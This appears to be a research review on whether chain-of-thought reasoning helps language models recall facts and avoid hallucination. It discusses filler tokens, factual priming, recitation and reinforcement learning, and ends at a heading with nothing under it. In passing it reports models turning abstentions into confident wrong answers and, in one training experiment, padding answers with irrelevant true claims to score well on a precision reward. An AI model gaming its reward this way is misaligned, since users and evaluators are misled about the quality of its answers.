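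Repeating a statement can make a model more likely to copy it. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Pythia models a false statement twice instead of once, models of every size chose the false answer 85% to 97% of the time. A reasoning trace that keeps repeating a recalled claim might also make the model more likely to copy that claim, whether or not it is true.

The evidence for each part of this explanation is fairly good, but none of these experiments tests the whole process. The words in the trace came from the question in the invented-creature problems, and the researchers wrote the statements in the experiments on capitals. A full test would have the model recall a real fact, write it down and then answer with attention to that part of the trace blocked.

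### Does a long trace draw attention away from the prompt?

A trace could also make a model attend less to what the user supplied. The evidence for this is weaker, and the best-known study concerns instructions, not facts in a passage. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests with rules that are easy to check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. Asking for chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

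They then measured the average attention each model gave to the words stating the rules while it wrote its answer. In most cases, this attention was lower when the answer followed a trace.

Some of that fall occurs because a head's attention weights over all earlier tokens add up to 1, so a trace leaves less for each token in the prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, each token in a 100-token prompt would get 1%. After a 400-token trace, each would get 0.2%, even if the head scored the prompt tokens exactly as before.

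Attention also fell more when reasoning made the model break a rule, which is harder to explain by arithmetic alone. But that comparison comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and is only a correlation. Li, Yu and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions. If long reasoning caused the problem by drawing attention away, longer reasoning should generally have done more harm.

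*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), however, compared successful and failed responses and suggests that too much attention to the instructions may interfere with reasoning. The two studies measure different kinds of failure, so both could be right.

ProbeRAG provides a more direct test because its training changes how much attention a model gives to conflicting statements in a passage. The training minimises

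loss = (1 − λ) × language loss + λ × attention loss

where the attention loss is lower when the model attends more to the flagged statements, and λ sets how much this counts. Accuracy was highest with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Above that, attention continued to rise but accuracy fell.

Separating a statement from the question doesn't always weaken the statement's influence either, and the effect varies by model. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers taken from the statement from 29% to 93%. It lowered the share by 38.8 percentage points in one Ministral model and by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B. However, the added text wasn't a chain of thought, and the models could write only ten tokens.

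## Why would thinking help a model recall a single fact?

Some factual questions can't be broken down into steps. To say what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, a model needs only one date. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year, 2019, with thinking off and the right one, 2018, with thinking on. Gekhman and colleagues, who use this example, propose that thinking helps with such questions because writing a reasoning trace gives the network more computation, and because related facts in the trace make the answer easier to recall.

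### Facts a model has learned but can't always produce

Thinking could help a model recall a fact because recall depends on how the question is put, as well as on whether the model has learned the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that had learned the same new facts from plain statements. Both could complete such statements almost perfectly (99.5% and 99.7%). One had earlier been trained on several forms of request, and it could also produce the new facts when prompted with a list. The other scored 0% on lists, even after four times as much training.

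Larger models have a milder version of this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, gives the example of a model that can answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. The researchers looked for facts that a model could supply when given the Wikipedia text leading up to them. They then asked about the same facts in ordinary questions, with thinking on and off. The last column below is the gain from thinking divided by the failures it could have fixed.

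| Model and type of question | Recalled without thinking | Gain from thinking | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original direction | 82.9% | 12 points | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed | 74% | 19 points | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 points | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 points | 55% |

Thinking produces larger gains in percentage points on reversed questions and on facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that it targets weaknesses in a model's recall. But those categories also had more failures to fix. Thinking fixed about the same share of GPT-5's failures on reversed questions as on direct ones, and it fixed a smaller share of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on rare facts than on popular ones.

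### The same models with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues compared the two modes in three hybrid models from 2025, using 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book sets, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. The questions they took from EntityQuestions were about who wrote a work, whom someone married, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, including at high k. A gain only at k = 1 would mean that the model became more reliable at giving answers it could already produce, while a gain at k = 100 suggests that it can produce answers it otherwise couldn't. Earlier studies of maths and programming mostly found only the gain in reliability when they compared a base model with a version trained to reason.

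To compare whole curves with one number, Gekhman and colleagues use a measure called Ω, the weighted average of the relative gains in pass@k:

Ω = Σ w_k × (on_k − off_k) / off_k

Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with thinking on and off, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Suppose thinking raises pass@1 from 20% to 26% and pass@10 from 50% to 55%. The relative gains are 30% and 10%, so with equal weights Ω is 0.20. Swapping the two gains would also give 0.20, even though the improvement would then be mostly in reach rather than reliability. Ω is useful for ranking conditions, but it can't replace the pass@k curves because it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

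The sampling settings could exaggerate the result for Qwen3-32B. The researchers followed the developer's recommendations, which differ by mode. The model picked each token from the most likely options making up 80% of the probability with thinking off, and 95% with thinking on. With thinking off, a correct answer that started with a token outside that 80% could never appear, no matter how many times the model tried. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes and still improved, so the difference in settings can't explain the whole effect.

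Thinking might also raise pass@100 just by making the answers more varied, which gives more chances of a correct one. Calderon and colleagues tested this on their own questions and found that reasoning models gave a larger share of correct answers to the same question with thinking on, which more variety alone wouldn't cause. Variety could still contribute at high k, since a model can become right more often while its remaining wrong answers become more varied.

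### What extra computation does

With thinking off, a model has to start answering right after the question. If 500 tokens come between the question and the answer, the network computes hidden states for each one, and its attention heads can draw on those states when it answers. This extra computation could help even if the tokens meant nothing.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing each trace with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered the question after this filler. The table compares the accuracy of single answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

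| Question set | Thinking off | Filler | Full thinking | Share of the gain from filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% | 77% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 87% |

So filler recovers most of the benefit when the model gets one try. The shares are approximate because the full-thinking figures come from a later analysis that left out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. Even if full thinking had answered all of those correctly, filler would account for 62% of the gain on the first set and 75% on the second. If full thinking had answered them all wrong, filler would have slightly beaten it on EntityQuestions.

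Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from the thinking mode itself, because the markers that open and close a trace might change the model's answer whatever is between them. To check, they also tried a very short trace that contained the phrase without repeating it. On the Pennington question, the long filler produced the right year and the short one didn't. The model's real trace for that question had contained nothing useful either, since it restated the question and planned a web search. A single question is weak evidence, especially when the wrong answer is only a year off.

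More filler helped only up to a point. On one of the question sets, the benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens, and filler of any length did worse than real traces in a comparison across all values of k.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what a network does while it processes filler, such as dots or a count like "1 2 3". The test questions included adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. Putting filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect, because a token's hidden state can only draw on earlier text.

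Brauer and colleagues could read the remembered numbers from the hidden states at the filler positions. They then copied those states from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The answer that fitted the copied fact rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The hidden states at the filler positions therefore carried information that affected the answer, although the filler was only dots with no information in them.

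This is less clearly evidence about recall, because the model also had to do arithmetic. When a question required adding two remembered numbers, both numbers were readable at the filler positions even when the answer was wrong, and only the sum was missing. Filler also raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, although those questions didn't require any remembered facts. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more relevant because its questions required only recalling a fact.

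Filler is also more limited than written reasoning, because a result can pass through only as many layers as the network has, however many dots there are. When a model writes out an intermediate result, that text goes back in at the first layer and the network can build on it. Brauer and colleagues saw this difference in the equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared at the same successive depths as when the model answered immediately, whereas with written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

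### Why earlier filler experiments found nothing

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced reasoning traces with rows of dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some, including two sets of factual and science questions. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports a similar lack of benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that transformers could learn to use dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks, but only with training designed for the purpose.

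Newer models can benefit from filler tokens without being trained to use them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably on maths problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51% of a set of competition problems with filler, compared with 45% without it. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well.

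Greater general ability, without training to reason, may be enough for a model to use the trace as working space whatever it contains. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both benefited in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, and neither had reinforcement learning for chain of thought.

The effect is also unreliable. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 43.2% to 56.8% but cut Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. Yet *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, by the same researcher, reports that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions that link two facts. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so that test relied on a workaround, and it's hard to say what caused the reversal.

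### How related facts make an answer easier to recall

Real traces for simple questions tend to contain facts related to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues call the effect of these facts factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to remember. Jin and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-2 XL, where the word "France" in a false statement made the model more likely to recall "Paris".

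Facts also take up tokens, so an experiment has to separate their meaning from the extra computation. The researchers processed each trace in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted complete factual statements and left out plans, keywords and comments about the question.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated information from the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that linked the answer to the question. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, which could be wrong.

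They then tested the remaining list in two ways. In the first test, the list replaced the trace in thinking mode, and the control was "Let me think." repeated to the same length. In the second, thinking was off and the list was added to the prompt as context. The control there was a sentence saying that the context contained no facts, also repeated to the same length.

The real facts did considerably better than the meaningless text in both tests, and they worked best when they replaced the trace. On EntityQuestions, the list of facts alone did as well as full thinking, although it was far shorter. The facts and the meaningless text were the same length, so extra computation can't explain why the facts did better.

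When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, but when given the rest of the list, the model still answered correctly with thinking off. With meaningless text of the same length in place of the list, it named the seventh king.

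This example shows that the list mattered, but it isn't a very pure case of priming. The question has steps, since going through the first nine items in a sequence helps to find the tenth. The strong result on EntityQuestions is better evidence of priming because naming the author of a book doesn't require steps.

A bigger concern is that the filtered lists could still give away the answer. The third step kept statements that mentioned the answer in another context, and the model might have copied the name from one of them. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that removed every statement containing the answer. It helped less than the original list but still clearly more than the meaningless text. Even the stricter version could hint at the answer without naming it, because some of the lists come from traces in which the model had already found the answer, which may have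 influenced the facts it chose.

Filler recovers about 80% of the gain on a single try, but Gekhman and colleagues give priming a larger role than this suggests because they look at the whole pass@k curve. At high k, filler falls well short of real thinking, while a short list of facts recovers most of the gain. This is probably because filler differs between attempts only in length, so the model keeps drawing from almost the same set of probable answers. Real traces bring up different facts each time, and one of them may lead to an answer that the others miss.

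The shares for the two mechanisms also can't be added, because a list of facts provides extra tokens as well as content, and on an easy question either might be enough. Filler could therefore account for 80% of the single-try gain and facts for most of it too.

### Asking a model to recite first

Writing down related knowledge before answering is older than reasoning models. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), Sun, Wang and colleagues had models recite a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. They compared this to finding the tenth decimal of π by reciting the digits, because a model has probably seen the digits in order but not a sentence about the tenth one. (The Sun and colleagues who tested plausible contradictions are a different group.)

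They sampled 20 recitations per question and took a vote on the answer. On TriviaQA, this raised the scores of the models UL2 and OPT from 48.7% to 53.4% and from 45.9% to 49.0%, respectively. But the comparison was with one direct answer, so the gains combine the effects of reciting and voting.

The error analysis separates the effect of reciting from the effect of voting. For UL2, 45.7% of individual recitations led to a correct response (33.6% contained the answer and 12.1% did not), compared with 48.7% accuracy for direct answers. For OPT, the figures were 42.6% and 45.9%. A single recitation therefore made both models slightly less accurate, and voting more than made up for the loss. Random sampling of the recitations may explain some of that loss.

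The quality of the recitations was a problem. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, UL2 scored 10.2% with no passage, 14.2% with the vote over its own recitations, and 41.0% with the correct passage.

More recent models seem to gain more from it. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, compared several prompting methods on two Qwen models, with these accuracies on sets of single-fact questions:

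| Model and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 28.7% | 51.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted chain of thought | 28.3% | 51.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recitation | 34.8% | 57.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 30.8% | 50.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, built-in thinking | 33.8% | 60.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, recitation | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.5% |

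Asking Qwen2.5 to reason didn't help, but asking it to recite relevant knowledge did. This fits the priming explanation, since both methods add tokens but only recitation asks for facts. Qwen3, a reasoning model, gained about as much from its built-in thinking as from recitation.

All the methods in these tests also received up to ten short facts retrieved from documents, with any that contained the answer removed, so the tests weren't fully closed-book. If recitation again included a vote over several attempts, voting would also account for some of its gain.

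### Choosing traces with correct facts

If facts in a trace help recall, a system could generate several traces and keep the ones with the best facts. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with 100 traces per question. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a search engine and then calculated the accuracy of answers from different groups of traces:

| Traces included | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
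|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those containing facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those containing only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Choosing traces with only correct facts raised accuracy by 3.4 and 2.9 points. The groups contain traces for the same questions, so easier questions can't explain the gain. False facts in a trace lower the chance of a correct final answer, and avoiding traces that contain them accounted for between a third and half of the gain.

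This method has limited practical use, because a system that can search the web to check every fact in 100 traces could usually just look up the answer. The researchers suggest using the checks during training instead, to reward a model for writing accurate intermediate facts, so that it needs no search engine when someone uses it. They haven't tested whether this works, and the model might learn to fill its traces with facts that are easy to get right but don't help.

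### Training a model to recall

Developers have mostly trained reasoning models on maths and programming, where checking an answer is easy. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt argue that these models therefore haven't learned to reason well about what they remember. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models. The models already wrote reasoning traces without that instruction, so the gain suggests their usual traces weren't the best they could produce.

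This effect is small compared with the effect of thinking itself. When Ma and Hewitt forced three of the models to leave the trace empty, recall fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, while a much smaller model with 1.5 billion weights lost less than a point. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format, as with the image models that got empty traces.

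They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model received 1 point for an answer that matched exactly, half a point for one that contained the correct answer, and a small penalty for the wrong format. Nothing in the reward judged the trace. These are its scores before and after:

| Question set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
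| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance. The table's scoring method extracts the answer from the response before grading it, and with this method the TriviaQA score rose by 9.9 points. It rose by 27.1 points when only exact matches counted, so most of that larger gain reflects tidier answers rather than better recall.

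The traces didn't look much better after training. They grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and often the trained model simply mentioned the correct answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt had hoped for richer chains of related ideas, such as listing Australia's major cities before naming its capital. They acknowledge that the model sometimes seems to just guess better after a brief trace.

Is the trace necessary for this improvement? In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who corrupted worked exemplars.) The reward depended only on whether a judge model accepted the answer. They removed test questions about facts that were also in the training data, so the models couldn't do better by memorising those facts.

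| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to the starting scores. On the first three sets, training also did better than prompting the untrained models to think step by step, which helped inconsistently. Learning what sort of answer a dataset expects could explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because training on one set also improved results on the others, apart from SimpleQA.

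The training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. On Natural Questions, the trained models did about as well with one or two tries as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. With 256 tries, the gap was considerably smaller. When the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before training, the trained model gave it as its main answer about 52% of the time. When it had never appeared in those attempts, the trained model still gave it 6% to 13% of the time.

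The questions that the untrained models had never answered correctly in 128 attempts were the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. The models occasionally produced a correct answer to these questions during training, and the reward made that answer more likely. On SimpleQA, correct answers were probably too rare for this to work.

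These results also affect how to interpret the gains Gekhman and colleagues found at k = 100. A model may still be able to produce an answer that doesn't appear in 100 attempts, and a gap that is clear at k = 100 could be smaller at k = 256. Thinking may help more than training for direct recall does, but the two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

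Ying and colleagues trained the priming step separately. Their model writes short facts and gets a reward when a second model uses them to answer the question correctly. The second model's weights are fixed, so any improvement has to come from the facts. On TriviaQA, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.6% to 54.0%. After a second round of training, in which the model reasoned and answered by itself, it reached 59.5%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning with chain of thought.

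The full method added much less for Qwen3-8B, which already gained from thinking, raising its score from 60.1% to 62.3%. The reward also doesn't stop a model from including the answer among the facts. The first model has then recalled the answer directly and the second only copies it, which is useful but isn't priming.

Unequal training may also explain part of the gap between thinking on and thinking off. A hybrid model uses the same weights in both modes, but its developer may have spent far more effort rewarding correct answers in thinking mode. Yang and colleagues gained 6 to 16 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA by training direct answers alone, which is in the same range as the gains from thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results with filler and fact lists show that the content and length of a trace matter in models as currently trained. To find out how much of thinking's advantage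 would remain, researchers would need to train both modes equally on recall and repeat the comparison.

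## Does thinking before answering reduce hallucination on factual questions?

Turning thinking on often makes a model's answers to factual questions more accurate, but making it think for longer usually doesn't improve them further. Even when a model recalls more facts with thinking on, it can make more false statements, because it may also attempt more questions.

### Turning thinking on

Zhao and colleagues tested six models on 800 SimpleQA questions, with thinking off and on. "On" meant a low setting, such as low effort for GPT-5 or a 256-token budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". The last column below shows wrong answers as a share of attempts.

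| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Abstained, off → on | Error rate per attempt, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
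| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 clearly benefited from thinking, which led it to attempt more questions, get twice as many right and give fewer wrong answers. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about two extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. When it answered, it was about as reliable as without thinking, but it answered more often and so gave about 150 more wrong answers across all 800 questions.

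Qwen3-8B's hallucination ratio fell by 47 points, the largest drop in the table, because the model declined two-thirds of the questions. It chose fairly well which ones to decline. Its share of correct answers fell only from 3.8% to 3.3%, whereas abstaining at random would have reduced it to about 1.6%. That is about 26 correct answers instead of 13.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking reduces hallucination in most models. It did lower the hallucination ratio in most of them, but only the two GPT-5 models became much less likely to be wrong when they gave an answer.

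Zhao and colleagues told the models to answer only if sure, but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because both declined more than 80% of questions when given it. GPT-5 mini still declined 37% of questions with thinking on, compared with 3% with it off, so thinking seems to have made it more cautious even without the instruction. Claude's results are harder to interpret because its prompt with thinking on also told it to use its whole token budget, which could explain part of the gap between its two modes.

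Thinking helped more on FRAMES, a set of questions that each need several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The error rate per attempt fell for all six models, for example from 60% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 89% to 69% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's error rate fell from 42% to 19%, but its hallucination ratio rose from 10.4% to 15.4% because it attempted 80% of the questions instead of 25%. It also gave more than four times as many correct answers, so the rise in that ratio doesn't mean that thinking made it worse at the task.

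### Thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues then left thinking turned on in 14 models and varied its length. They used questions from SimpleQA and FRAMES, plus 600 from FACTS Parametric, a set based on things people want to know.

Accuracy rose consistently only in the two Gemini 2.5 models, whose starting budget of 256 tokens often ran out before they finished reasoning. Raising the budget to 1,024 tokens increased their SimpleQA accuracy by more than 6 points, but raising it to 2,048 brought no further gain. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy.

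Wrong answers often became more common. These are the clearest changes on SimpleQA:

| Model | Change in hallucination ratio with longer thinking |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

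Low-effort thinking had cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24.5% to 14.9%, so an increase of 9 points almost cancels that reduction. GPT-5 still got about twice as many questions right as it did without thinking.

Most of the new errors came from questions that the model had previously declined. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort. Models that improved mostly did so by declining questions they had previously answered wrongly. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly, it declined 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly.

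Such percentages partly result from how the test is designed. Suppose a model at low effort gets 5% of questions right, gets 35% wrong and declines 60%. New errors at high effort can only come from the 65% it didn't get wrong, and it declined about 92% of those. So even if the new errors were spread at random, about 92% would be on questions the model had declined. Zhao and colleagues also compare only one response at each setting, and some answers would change even if they ran the same setting twice.

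Better evidence comes from the totals. If accuracy stays flat while wrong answers increase, abstentions must have fallen by the same amount.

Why longer thinking makes some models more willing to answer is less clear. Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest that a model may invent support for an early guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash may abstain more on small budgets simply because it runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. When asked for the amount of a particular bail bond, it abstained when a 256-token budget cut its reasoning short, but gave a confident wrong figure with 512 tokens. The lack of any gain in accuracy is easier to explain, because thinking can't recover a fact that the weights don't contain.

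A similar pattern has appeared in a more recent model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card (the document of test results Anthropic published with it), the blogger thezvi writes that thinking improves the model's answers, but higher effort often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer.

Telling a model that it may abstain can reduce hallucination more than having it think longer. Without the instruction to answer only if sure, Qwen3-8B's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA was above 90%, compared with 30.0% with the instruction and its normal thinking length. The ratios for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were above 70%. Longer thinking didn't consistently reduce any of these figures.

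### Voting over several answers

Extra computation reduces wrong answers more reliably when it is used for several separate attempts. Zhao and colleagues sampled five models up to 15 times per question and took the most common answer. The hallucination ratio fell for all five, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA.

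The next table covers questions that a model got wrong with one sample but not with 15, and shows what replaced the wrong answer.

| Model | SimpleQA, abstained | SimpleQA, correct | FACTS, abstained | FACTS, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9% | 26.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 20.4% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 43.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 3.3% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
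| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 7.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% |

Abstention probably wins many of these votes because the wrong guesses are split among different answers. If a model answers "I don't know" in five of 15 samples and gives five different wrong names twice each in the other ten, abstention wins, although a single sample would be wrong two times out of three.

Voting therefore measures how consistent the model's answers are. It can't catch a false answer that the model gives nearly every time, and it costs about 15 times as much as a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception in the table, because two-thirds of its changed answers on FACTS became correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned more of the facts in that set, because the questions resemble web searches and Google trained the model.

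### Prompting an ordinary model to check itself

Researchers tried to reduce hallucination through prompting before reasoning models were common. The best-known method is from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model works in four steps:

1. It drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as where each politician was born.
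3. It answers those questions. In the stronger versions, it can't see the draft at this point, so it can't copy its own mistakes.
4. It rewrites the draft using the results.

This can work because a model may wrongly include someone in a list but give the right birthplace when asked about that person directly. On one set of list questions, the method raised Llama 65B's precision, the share of listed names that were correct, from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per answer fell by more than three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method therefore improved precision by removing names, not by helping the model recall more correct ones.

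Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not reduce hallucination in the Llama 2 chat model that Dhuliawala and colleagues tested. Later results also give little reason to expect a reduction. Ying and colleagues found that prompted chain of thought left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three sets of single-fact questions almost unchanged, while reciting related knowledge improved it. Their tests measured accuracy, though, and a prompt could also reduce false statements by making a model abstain more often.

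### Long answers

A long answer can be partly true, so counting answers as right or wrong doesn't work. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured precision as the share of an answer's claims that are supported. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who explained pass@k.) They used VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

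They compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, on six sets of requests such as "Tell me a bio of" a named person. These are the averages:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | n/a |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | n/a |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

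QwQ gave more supported facts than Qwen 2.5, but its unsupported claims grew faster. R1 did worse than V3 on both measures. Yet when GPT-4o judged how well the answers followed the request, it chose the reasoning models' answers more often than not. A user might also prefer them without noticing that they contain more errors.

An unsupported claim may be true but hard to find online, so these figures probably overstate the number of falsehoods. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of writing a trace, because the reasoning models had extra training. Chen and colleagues suspect that this training caused the difference, since developers mostly reward reasoning models for solving maths and programming problems.

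They therefore trained a model to reason about facts, using a reward designed for long answers. Rewarding precision alone would encourage short answers, because it is easier to state five facts correctly than 50. Their full reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set how much detail and the judge's preference count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

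For example, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 5/6, or 0.83, for precision. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores 40/51, or 0.78. If λ is 0.1, the detail term adds 0.18 to the short answer and 0.37 to the long one, so the long answer gets the higher total score.

Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of factual reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with different parts of the reward:

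| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

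The version with the highest precision also did worst with the judge, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave little information about him and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the preference term reduced this padding. Chen and colleagues' main version uses the precision and preference terms but not the detail term.

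Unsupported claims fell by half in that version while supported ones increased, so the model didn't improve just by writing less. The initial training on examples contributed 10.9 of the 23.1 points gained in precision but made answers less detailed. Reinforcement learning then restored the detail and improved precision further.

It is less certain that the reasoning trace was responsible. The main comparisons don't include a model trained with the same reward but without a trace. Yang, Zang and colleagues also improved short answers by training models to respond immediately. No human checked the long answers. Training and testing both used VeriScore, so the trained model may have learned to make claims that VeriScore tends to accept, although a different language model did the checking in each.

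### Questions about things that don't exist

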